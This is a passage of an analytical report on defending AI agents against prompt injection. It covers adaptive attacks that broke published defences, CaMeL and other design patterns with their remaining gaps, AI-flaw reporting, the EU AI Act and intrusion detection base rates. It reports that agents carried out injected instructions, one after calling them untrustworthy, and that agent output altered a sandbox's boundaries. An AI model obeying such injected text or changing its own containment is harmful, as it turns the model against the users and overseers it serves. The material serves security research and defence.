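Eight of the twelve were tested on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an AI agent handles messages, calendars and travel. The table gives the results of the evolutionary search on 80 scenarios. All rows use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro except MetaSecAlign, a modified version of Meta's Llama. The "fixed" column gives the share of scenarios in which one standard injection worked, and the "adaptive" column gives the share in which the search succeeded within 800 queries. The median number of queries is for successful searches only.

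| Defence | Fixed | Adaptive | Median queries | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |

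Reinforcement learning did as well against the other four. It succeeded in 98 per cent of cases against RPO and in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it got the model to perform the attacker's task instead of the user's with more than 80 per cent accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

The result for GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, shows how little a fixed test can reveal. With no added defence, the model resisted the standard injection in every scenario, but the search succeeded in 75 per cent of them. Someone could have added a useless filter to this model, run only the fixed test and reported perfect security.

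In the contest, participants wrote injections one at a time, watched what the agent did and tried again, without knowing whether a defence was in place. Together they beat all 40 challenges. On the 29 scenarios that both they and the search program attempted, the participants together broke all 29, the program broke 69 per cent, and the best individual who tried them all broke 75 per cent.

Some defences look much better when measured by the share of submissions that succeeded. MELON cut that share from 11.1 to 0.4 per cent against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Spotlighting coincided with a rise from 28.8 to 43.7 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Flash, which suggests that differences between participants, or in how hard they tried, affect these figures a good deal.

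Nasr and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the defences, because they followed each defence's original evaluation where they could, so the benchmarks differ. They are also cautious about comparing human attackers with programs. Contestants ranged from experts to beginners, some may have submitted entries automatically, and a human attempt takes far longer than a program's. Many people also tried each scenario, while the program had only one run.

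A more important limit for the general argument is that Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computing power and tested whether a defence could be broken, not how much it would cost to break. Their results are strong evidence against the claim that attacks have stopped working, but they show less about whether attacks are still worth the cost. The team also left out systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted material, because the attack would have been bound to fail in most of the selected scenarios.

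He and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2026, with smaller models and seven defences. For each defence on Qwen3-4B, they took the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive one. On average, the fixed attacks succeeded in 21.7 per cent of cases and the adaptive ones in 41.8 per cent. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. However, they tested the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, chosen because the undefended model was already vulnerable in those cases. Some of the gap may therefore come from the choice of cases.

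### What happens when an attacker tries again

If each of k independent tries has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. This formula, which is behind the earlier spam example, gives about 63 per cent for a hundred tries at 1 per cent each. Real tries are not independent, partly because some targets are weaker than others and partly because attackers learn. For the same average chance per try, differences between targets make the true figure lower than the formula gives, while learning makes it higher.

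Suppose one target in ten has a 10 per cent chance of being broken on each try, and the other nine can't be broken. The average chance per try is still 1 per cent. After a hundred tries on each target, the attacker has almost certainly broken the weak one and none of the others, so the success rate per target is about 10 per cent instead of 63 per cent.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes a similar pattern in jailbreak data. For any single prompt, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. The average over many prompts can shrink much more slowly, because some prompts are far less likely to work than others. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, adds that the wording matters too. If an attacker varies a prompt at random and requests several answers to each variant, the answers to one variant share its strengths and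 weaknesses. Biroli's statistical model, fitted to results with up to 100 variants per prompt, could predict the success rate with 10,000 variants. This is useful to a defender who can run only a short test, but the model does not cover attackers who adjust each attempt based on the last.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much such learning helps an attacker. In their benchmark, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, one language model attacks another in 21 scenarios. In one, the attacker tries to extract a password; in another, it tries to get a paper accepted by forging a change to the reviewers' scores. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees all the earlier replies, while the defender starts each round with no memory of the previous ones. Each defending model faced 315 contests.

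| Defending model | Success in round 1 | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

More tries alone do not explain the rise. In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers who also had 15 tries but could not see this history won none. When the defending model could remember the conversation, attackers' wins also fell, from 31 of 54 to 17 of 54, but real attackers can often get around this by opening a new session.

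Most combinations of attacker, defender and scenario had only five contests, and the agents had no real tools to misuse. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so a longer contest would probably have exposed more failures. The success rate for a single try is therefore not enough to predict whether the simple formula will come out too high or too low.

### Does a record of broken defences show that research does not help?

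Breaking a defence refutes a claim of security by showing that at least one attack works. It does not show that the defence achieved nothing, and Tramèr and colleagues expressly declined to say that the techniques they broke had no merit. Adversarial training has also survived. When Athalye and colleagues attacked a model trained by Madry's method, it still classified 47 per cent of the images correctly, while several of the other defended models classified none correctly.

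The defences that have survived are limited, though. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training scales poorly to large models, does not carry over to other kinds of attack and makes a model less accurate on ordinary images. Certified defences offer proofs, but typically only for changes even smaller than those people fail to notice. Research on the toy problem has therefore made some progress but delivered little or no security.

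It is fairer to judge research by whether attacks succeed less often when the attacker's effort is held constant. The figures from Nasr and colleagues allow a rough comparison of this kind. Spotlighting made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but for GPT-5 Mini it cut the success rate of the same search from 75 to 47 per cent. PIGuard cut the rate for Gemini from 100 to 71 per cent, and the median successful search needed 46 queries instead of 13. However, the agent then completed only 39 per cent of its ordinary tasks instead of 74. Developers' own results also suggest that success rates can come down, as they show steep falls between models released months apart.

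RETA, the defence that He and colleagues propose, has better reported results. It trains an agent to check before each action whether that action follows from the user's request, using a deliberately varied set of attacks. The most successful adaptive attack worked in 57.5 per cent of cases against undefended Qwen3-4B and 7.5 per cent against RETA, with hardly any loss on ordinary tasks. But 7.5 per cent is 3 cases out of 40, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 20 per cent. In some of the failures, the agent wrote that the injected instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out.

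RETA's results also call for caution because He and colleagues tested their own defence, as the developers of the thirteen defences broken in 2020 had done. In their tests, adaptive attacks on models defended with MetaSecAlign succeeded on average in 12.5 per cent of cases or fewer, whereas the search by Nasr and colleagues broke a larger MetaSecAlign model in 96 per cent of cases. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but RETA may not yet have been tested against a strong enough attack.

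Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack. They see this as progress against the average attack, but argue that security depends on the worst one, where they see barely any improvement. The distinction matters less if the aim is to make attacks unprofitable, because a defence that stops most attacks raises the attacker's costs. But other developments may lower those costs. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and that each defence needed its own. Five years later, Nasr and colleagues used one search program against eight defences, and its successful searches typically took fewer than a hundred queries. A defence that triples the number of queries an attack needs helps little if each query becomes ten times cheaper.

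The people who broke these defences were also doing research, which has produced better tests. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) describes one that a company can run before release. The test starts with an attack on an early, weak version of a model, saved during training, and adapts it to each later saved version. Against a defence called SecAlign, a standard attack had succeeded in 6 per cent of cases on one model, while this test reached as much as 96 per cent across three models. Outsiders don't normally have the intermediate versions, but Yang and colleagues reached similar rates using only weights that would be public for an open model. The weakness was therefore real, and the developers could have found it first at about the cost of a standard evaluation.

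Better tests improve security only if developers use them. Nasr and colleagues consider the adaptive testing of language-model defences worse than the testing of image defences was a decade ago, even though the lessons from image defences had been published for years. Part of the problem is therefore that existing knowledge isn't being applied, which more research alone would not fix.

Repeated failures of defences don't prove that security is impossible, and Rando and colleagues don't call for research to stop. They want researchers to state in their papers whether they aim to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding. Demonstrating a real danger can be valuable even if nobody can define the harm exactly. For scientific understanding, they recommend small, formal problems on which researchers can measure progress, such as jailbreaks in which the attacker may add only a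 short text of fixed length. If the field can't solve these problems, they see little hope of securing language models in general.

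## The case for safer system design and stronger incentives

Even if nobody can build a language model that attackers cannot fool, developers can limit the harm a fooled model does. Security engineers have long protected systems from unreliable software by giving each program only the access it needs (*least privilege*), keeping data from outsiders apart from the commands that control a system, and asking a person to approve risky actions. On this view, developers should apply the same measures to AI and stop relying on the model's judgement.

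Other critics of the call for more research think companies lack a reason to use what they already know. These critics want legal duties for the companies that sell or use AI systems, and better reporting of the systems' flaws.

### Assuming that attackers can fool the model

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made the case for safer design in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. An attacker types a database command into a web form, perhaps in the name field, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database never treats the text as a command.

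A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the whole text so far. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, therefore thinks that prompt injection may never have a comparable fix. Developers can train a model to give priority to its owner's instructions, or mark which text is untrusted, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. The NCSC post calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its special powers on the attacker's behalf.

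In the post, David C recommends safeguards in ordinary code, which apply the same rule whatever the model has read. One such rule, taken from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that while a model processes someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email could not open the user's files, because the stranger couldn't. David C also recommends logging failed actions, since attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failures can give early warning. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

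The security writer Bruce Schneier is just as pessimistic about present systems. In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025), he wrote that "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, which he and Barath Raghavan published in January 2026, compares a language model with a drive-through worker, who would refuse to hand over the cash drawer if a customer's order included an instruction to do so. It suggests that an agent can be only two of three things: fast, smart and secure. A restaurant should choose fast and secure, with a model that handles food orders and passes everything else to a manager.

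Schneier does not oppose research, though. The 2026 essay calls prompt injection "an unsolvable problem", but soon afterwards says that nobody knows whether a model could be immune while it receives commands and untrusted text through the same channel. The second statement is easier to defend. Schneier and Raghavan also write that resistance requires "fundamental advances in AI science". In an earlier essay, *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier expected some AI researcher to find a way to separate commands from data one day. His design advice is meant for the meantime.

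Ordinary controls can also fail when they are applied to an agent. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports examples that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), gave at a conference in June 2026. In some attacks, an allow-list, which names the commands a program may run without asking, made the attacker's work easier because it already included every command the attacker needed. In others, the agent's output changed the boundaries of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

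Fogel also discussed Meta's "rule of two", under which an agent should do at most two of three things in one session without human approval: access private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. An agent that can do all three is especially dangerous. Fogel called the rule helpful but incomplete, since researchers have shown attacks that need only two. He recommended automated monitoring that can stop an agent within minutes, and login credentials that expire quickly. He works for a security vendor, Pillar Security, so he has a commercial interest, but his examples show that a control has to be outside the agent's reach.

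### Six design patterns

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues from companies and universities including Google, IBM and ETH Zurich turned this general advice into designs that developers can copy. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with today's language models, so each design restricts what the agent can do.

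| Pattern | How it works | Main cost or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The agent can do only what developers foresaw |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted data | An attacker can still change the content of an action |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Some tasks cannot be split up this way |
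| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads untrusted text | The reading model can still return false information |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls tools and reading models | An attacker can still change the data in the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its final answer | The answer can take less account of what the user wrote |

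Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. Under the second pattern, the assistant commits to two actions, reading the calendar and emailing the boss. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third action or change the recipient, but it can change the message the boss receives.

Human approval offers limited protection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that organises files by running commands on the user's computer. If it asked for approval before each command, most users would not understand what they were approving, and an attacker could disguise a harmful command as a harmless one. Approval is more practical for emails, at least when the user can read them on a screen, but even a careful reader may miss data hidden in non-printing characters.

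### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, is the best-known "code then execute" system. It grew out of the dual LLM pattern, which Willison had proposed in a blog post two years earlier. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the CaMeL paper's example of what the older design missed. In this example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

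1. *Planning.* A first language model, the planner, sees only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python programming language: find the notes, extract the document's name, extract Bob's address, fetch the document and send it. At this point no model has read the notes.
2. *Fetching.* An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the notes and attaches tags that record where they came from and who may read them. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities.
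3. *Reading.* A second language model, the reader, receives the notes and has to return an email address. It has no tools. The interpreter stores its answer in a variable, and the planner never sees the contents.
4. *Tracking.* Because the address came from the notes, the interpreter treats it as no more trustworthy than the notes. It does the same for anything computed from the address.
5. *Checking.* Before sending the document, the interpreter runs a security rule on the action and the tags of its inputs. If the rule allows a document to go only to trusted recipients and the address is unknown, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

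Now suppose an attacker has edited the notes. If the attacker adds an instruction to forward all the user's files, nothing happens, because the program contains no such step. If the attacker instead replaces Bob's address with another one, the reader returns a valid address and the program continues as planned. A plain dual LLM system would then send the document to the attacker, but in CaMeL the rule in the last step prevents this.

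The rule cannot distinguish the attacker's address from a genuine new address for Bob, since both would come from the same untrusted file. The user then has to decide, and may approve the address without looking. CaMeL's creators acknowledge this risk of "user fatigue", and also that somebody has to write and update the rules. The rules also don't stop every substitution. If the attacker replaces the document's name with that of another file Bob is allowed to read, Bob receives the wrong file.

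Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees, and he liked that it did not rely on more AI to detect attacks. He argues that, in security, even a filter that catches 99 per cent of attacks is a failure. In *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, Schneier also called CaMeL an important advance.

### What CaMeL blocks and which tasks it loses

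CaMeL's creators wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the simulated workplace on which Nasr and colleagues later broke eight other defences. Others who have rerun CaMeL confirm that it is secure but report that it leaves many tasks unfinished. *SecureClaw* (2026) found that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks and 195 of the 629 tasks it attempted under attack. The SecureClaw system completed 59 of the ordinary tasks and 356 of those under attack.

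The creators of a competing system ran this comparison and had to adapt CaMeL's software to fit their tests, so the figures may understate what CaMeL can do. CaMeL is sensitive to its setup. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, the planner needs to know the format of each tool's output in advance because it writes the code that handles the output before seeing any. An ordinary agent can work out the format from the output itself. AgentDojo's standard descriptions omit the format, so CaMeL's creators had to add it for their own evaluation.

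Results on a fixed set of 629 attacks would be weak evidence that a filter is secure, but CaMeL's security rests mainly on its structure. An attacker can't add a step to a finished program by rewording an injection, however many times they try.

However, the security rules matter a great deal. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes reruns of CaMeL with the rules on and off. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its usefulness fell sharply. With them off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded when the system used the model MiMo-v2.5, so keeping the planner away from hostile text was not enough by itself.

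Two more attacks succeeded without the rules because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that went through the file and had a matching tool ready for each possible instruction, which in effect gave control to whoever had written the file. Requests like this are hard for any system of this kind because the user wants untrusted text to decide what happens. CaMeL's creators excluded a similar case, a payment directed by a document, from the attacks it is meant to stop.

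CaMeL also struggles when the right next step depends on what an earlier step finds. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that answers questions from a company's databases. An ordinary agent can try another query if the first results don't answer the question, but an agent that must write its whole program first can't. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences on tasks that require more of this adjustment than AgentDojo's do. All the defended agents that used OpenAI's GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks than the same model with no defence.

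Agents that operate a computer through its screen have this problem at almost every step, because they need to look before each click. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, got round part of it by having the planner write many alternative branches in advance, such as what to do if a cookie banner appears. Their programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that an unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the protected version completed 62 (57 per cent) when it could try five plans for each task, but only 31 with a single plan. The higher figure is achievable only if something can pick out the successful plan from the five.

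### Why isolation cannot correct a verdict

Foerster and colleagues distinguish two kinds of protection. *Control flow integrity* means the attacker cannot change which actions a program contains or the conditions under which they run. *Data flow security* means the attacker cannot corrupt the information those actions and conditions use. Isolating the planner guarantees only control flow integrity, so an attacker can still feed the reader false information and steer the program down an existing branch.

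They demonstrated this with web advertisements. One advertisement imitated a cookie banner. The agent's plan allowed it to click on such banners to close them, so it clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. In another attack, they changed the pixels of an advertisement so that the reader reported the wrong place to click. This worked even when a second model checked the reader's answer.

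For an assistant that sends documents, security rules can catch much of this, since the system can check whether a recipient is trusted. Rules help an intrusion detector less, because its job is to judge traffic that an attacker may have written. A tag can record that the traffic came from outside, but so does harmless traffic, so the tag can't show whether the detector's judgement is right.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe a version of CaMeL that makes the difficulty easy to see, because several of their examples come from a security operations centre, the team that watches over an organisation's network. CaMeLoT checks the planner's whole program before any of it runs. It turns the program into a diagram of every possible sequence of steps, and a standard tool searches the diagram for a sequence that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planner has to revise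 the program. One of the rules requires the incident response team to approve any decision to disconnect a machine:

Always( isolated(host) ⇒ IR_approval(host, isolation) )

This rule is useful if an attacker sends traffic designed to make a hospital's main server look infected, hoping that the detector will disconnect it, because the agent now has to ask a person first. But suppose the server really is infected, and the intruder has disguised the traffic as a routine backup. The reader reports that the traffic is harmless, so the program leaves the server connected. The rule is still satisfied, because it requires approval only before a disconnection, and the agent never tried to disconnect the server.

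A rule that requires action has the same gap. Nikolaou and colleagues also want every incident ticket to end in a resolution or in escalation to the response team:

Always( open(ticket) ⇒ Eventually( closed(ticket) ) )

A mistaken verdict also satisfies this, since the agent can close the ticket as a false alarm. The owner could make staff confirm every "harmless" verdict, but then the staff would be checking all the traffic themselves, which is the work the detector was supposed to save.

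Isolation still helps a defender. It can keep text in a log file from making a security agent delete evidence or hand over passwords, and it can confine a mistake to one item. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a separate model reads each file and decides whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can at worst be misclassified as an invoice, and the attacker could have achieved the same by submitting a real one. That failure is tolerable in an invoice sorter but more serious in an intrusion detector, where one hostile connection that passes as harmless may be all the attacker wants.

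### Why AI flaws go unreported

Safer designs protect only the organisations that adopt them, and the results for CaMeL show why many would rather not. Protections against SQL injection also spread slowly. David C writes that researchers described the attack in the 1990s but that it peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few of their owners had protected them. It took a decade of break-ins and leaks before defaults became safer. SQL injection lasted that long despite having a clean technical fix, so the lack of a fix cannot be the only reason vulnerabilities persist.

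Companies usually learn of flaws in ordinary software through a public reporting system. A researcher who finds one tells the maker, the maker prepares a repair, and the flaw receives an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which other organisations use to check their own systems. AI flaws fit this system badly. In July 2022, CSET and a Stanford University programme held a workshop on the problem for people from industry, universities, government and the law. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, reported its conclusions and explained why AI flaws are different:

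- The flaw comes from the interaction of training data and training method, so there may be no faulty line of code to correct.
- Repairing it may require expensive retraining, which can make the model worse at its ordinary work, or may not be possible at all.
- A model that its owner retrains often may lose one flaw and gain another, and two customers' versions of the same model may have different flaws.
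- People may disagree about what counts as an attack. Someone who wears sunglasses can confuse a facial recognition system without meaning any harm.

Owners may therefore keep using a system they know is vulnerable, and they have little reason to tell anyone. Participants from companies and government said they would benefit from exchanging information regularly but had no trusted forum for it. Many security teams lack the expertise to notice an attack on a model. Musser and colleagues expected the problem to stay mostly hidden until long after attackers had begun to exploit it.

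Reporting has grown since then, but it still has large gaps. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap*, compared nine collections of AI incidents in June 2025. Only one focused on AI security. The others mixed such cases with biased decisions, deepfakes, ordinary software flaws or attacks in which AI was the tool. Three accepted reports directly from users, and only one used anonymous reports. Most relied on published research and news stories, which will seldom include attacks that companies keep quiet.

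Most participants at the CSET workshop thought that the existing processes were broad enough to cover many AI flaws, with some adjustment, but Bieringer and colleagues consider that approach "doomed to fail". To let others check a flaw in a model, a reporter may have to reveal the model or its training data, which the owner treats as a trade secret. The same evasion attack may also work on many models, so it is unclear who is responsible for it. Bieringer and colleagues propose an independent body to oversee reporting and guide the organisations affected. The workshop participants had more direct experience of running the existing processes, but Bieringer and colleagues identify an obstacle that extra training for security teams would not remove.

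### What the CSET workshop recommended

The workshop produced eleven recommendations under four headings. Musser and colleagues note that a majority of participants endorsed them, though not every author supports each one.

| Heading | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Extending ordinary cybersecurity | Manage security risks throughout an AI system's life; experiment with extending existing processes to AI flaws; consult researchers on bias and robustness |
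| Sharing information and changing habits | Set up arrangements for sharing information about threats; build security into every stage of development; be open about high-risk systems |
| Clarifying the law | Regulators should explain how AI security fits their existing powers; leave anti-hacking laws unchanged for now |
| Supporting research | Bring AI security researchers and security practitioners together; give security more weight in public AI funding; provide test facilities or enable audits, beyond writing standards |

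Musser and colleagues write that many of the barriers to secure AI are "social and cultural in nature, not technical". Researchers and companies compete on small gains in accuracy, and popular programming tools often use faster but less secure settings by default. A team that thinks about security only after training a model may be unable to reverse such choices. Musser and colleagues argue that technical measures can do little to make AI systems safer in general as long as security is a secondary priority.

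The law also put little pressure on American companies. The United States had no general cybersecurity law that set clear duties for most companies, and courts had almost never ruled on who was liable for poor security. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, might act against a company that exaggerated its model's robustness, but its authority over weak security alone was uncertain. Much of the main anti-hacking law depends on whether someone entered a computer without permission, and an attacker who fools a model through its normal input may not have done so. Participants still advised against a new offence, because it could easily cover legitimate behaviour too.

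The workshop also supports more research, but its participants doubt that research will help much unless organisations have reasons to use it. Musser and colleagues report that, by some counts, less than 1 per cent of academic AI research dealt with attacks on machine learning, and that much of that work assumed unrealistic attackers, such as ones who can alter single pixels in an image. They saw a role for public money because they expected industry to invest too little in security, which is also DARPA's argument for AI Forge.

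### A legal duty in the European Union

The European Union has gone further and made security a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems under its AI Act. Under paragraph 5 of the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks such as poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, evasion (which the Act also calls "adversarial examples") and confidentiality attacks.

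None of this applies yet. In May 2026 the Council and the European Parliament amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products under Annex I.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Without a standard, a company must decide for itself what counts as an "appropriate" defence against evasion or poisoning. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the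 EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte et al., compares the legal requirements with machine learning research and also finds shortcomings in the provisions.

Article 15 gives companies a reason to spend money on security and lists attacks that ordinary security rules might overlook, but it can't provide a way to stop those attacks. If regulators interpret "resilient" strictly, some companies could comply only by not using a model for the task. If they interpret it loosely, they might accept the kind of defence that adaptive attackers broke in 2025. Setting a sensible standard between the two requires tests that measure how well a defence resists attacks, and developing those tests is a subject for research.

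### Safer designs as a product of research

Supporters of research can fairly reply to the case for safer design that AI security researchers produced the designs. The NCSC post credits the paper on CaMeL and the later work on design patterns. Florian Tramèr, whose attacks on other people's defences helped create the pessimism about research, co-authored both the work on design patterns and the computer-use version of CaMeL. CaMeL's creators also noticed that the dual LLM pattern let an attacker replace Bob's address.

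CaMeL's main ideas are to track where information flows and to attach permissions to data. Nikolaou and colleagues trace these ideas to computer security papers from 1977 and 1982. The idea of separating a planner from a reader first appeared on a software developer's blog. AI researchers then combined these ideas, found the gaps and measured the results. This work supports the case for research on how to build systems around models, but it doesn't show that researchers can make the models themselves hard to fool.

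General progress in AI may also help indirectly. Foerster and colleagues found that their protected agents' success depended mostly on the planner. When they kept the planner and changed the model that read the screen, the agents completed 65 to 68 per cent of 60 tasks within five tries. When they compared nine planners on 17 tasks, the best, GPT-5, completed 12 and the next best 10. A better planner accounts for more of what can go wrong, so it makes an isolated agent more useful without weakening the isolation. As models improve, safe design may therefore reduce agents' usefulness less, even if the models remain just as easy to deceive.

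The remaining disagreement is partly about timing. Schneier and the NCSC want companies to restrict agents now and leave some tasks to people, whatever researchers may achieve later. Those who expect research to succeed have less reason to accept restrictions that halve an agent's usefulness, particularly when developers report that fewer attacks succeed with each new model. For a task such as sending documents, the cautious position has better support, because one successful attack can do a lot of harm and a company can add rules to the system without waiting for a better model.

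The other disagreement is about tasks that depend on the model's judgement, such as detecting intruders. A company can forbid its email assistant to send files to strangers, but its intrusion detector has to examine hostile traffic to do its job. The company can limit the damage from a missed attack by dividing its network into sections and restricting what each account may do, and stronger incentives might persuade it to do so. These measures don't reduce the number of attacks the detector misses. That requires improving the model or finding another way to detect intruders, and the case for research is strongest there.

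## Whether learned intrusion detection gains more than attacks on it cost

An intrusion detector has to examine hostile traffic, so attackers will always have some chance to fool it. The detector may still be worth having if it catches enough of the attacks that other defences would miss and its false alarms don't use up the time of the people who check them.

### From traffic to alarm

Computers exchange data over a network in small units called packets. A network intrusion detection system (NIDS, or IDS for short) typically groups packets into flows, each of which is one connection between two machines, and calculates numbers called features for each flow. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) used 30 features, including packet sizes and the gaps between packets. Many attacks leave traces in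 these numbers. For example, a flood of requests meant to overwhelm a server produces unusually many packets per second.

The features have very different scales, so developers usually standardise them. They take a feature's value x, subtract its average μ in the training data and divide by its standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the values spread:

z = (x − μ) / σ

If flows last 20 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, a 50-second flow has a standardised duration of 3. The model computes its score from the standardised features. A lower alarm threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms.

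Some models learn from flows that people have labelled as hostile or harmless. Others learn only what normal traffic looks like and treat large departures from it as suspicious. One example is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a flow's features and then reconstructs them. Developers train it on harmless traffic, so it reconstructs normal flows well, and a large error suggests a flow is unusual.

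Older detectors rely on signatures, patterns that analysts write to match known attacks. *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems*, a July survey by Liu, Tayeen and colleagues (2026), describes signatures as effective against known attacks but limited against new ones. A model of normal traffic can catch an attack that nobody has described yet, although it may raise more false alarms when normal behaviour changes, for example when a company installs a new backup program. Flow features also help when traffic is encrypted, because the timing and volume of the flow remain visible even though a signature for certain text no longer works.

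### Why most alarms can be false

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary events, and this limits how useful alarms can be. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrated the problem with a small network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day that leave ten records each, so 20 of the million records come from attacks. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 99 per cent of these records and for 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones:

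- Real alarms: 20 × 0.99 ≈ 20
- False alarms: 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 20 / (20 + 1,000) ≈ 2%

The detector classifies 99.9 per cent of records correctly, yet 98 per cent of its alarms are false. Catching the 1 per cent of attack records it misses would hardly change this, but raising fewer alarms on harmless records would. At one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, there would be about ten false alarms a day, and two-thirds of all alarms would be real. Axelsson doubted that detectors could reach such a low rate and still catch most attacks. He also expected that staff who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore every alarm.

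Checking 1,020 alarms at five minutes each takes 85 hours, which is more than a day's work for ten people. If the staff have time for only 100 alarms and pick them at random, they will see about two of the 20 real ones. Because each intrusion sets off about ten alarms, they have about a 64 per cent chance of checking at least one from a given intrusion, though they still have to recognise it among some 98 false ones.

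### Why laboratory accuracy misleads

Research papers usually test detectors on data that contains far more attacks than a real network. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2023) tested a support vector machine, a model that learns a boundary between hostile and harmless flows. In the paper's March 2026 revision, the model caught every attack, and 99.6 per cent of its alarms were real. The published figures imply that about half of the test flows were attacks and that about 0.4 per cent of the harmless flows set off an alarm. On Axelsson's network, the same model would raise 4,000 false alarms a day alongside 20 real ones, so only about 0.5 per cent of its alarms would be real.

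The most accurate model that Raj and colleagues tested classified 99.98 per cent of flows correctly, but nearly three-quarters of the flows in their data were attacks. Attacks are far rarer on Axelsson's network, where there would be ten false alarms for each real one even if only 0.02 per cent of harmless records set off an alarm.

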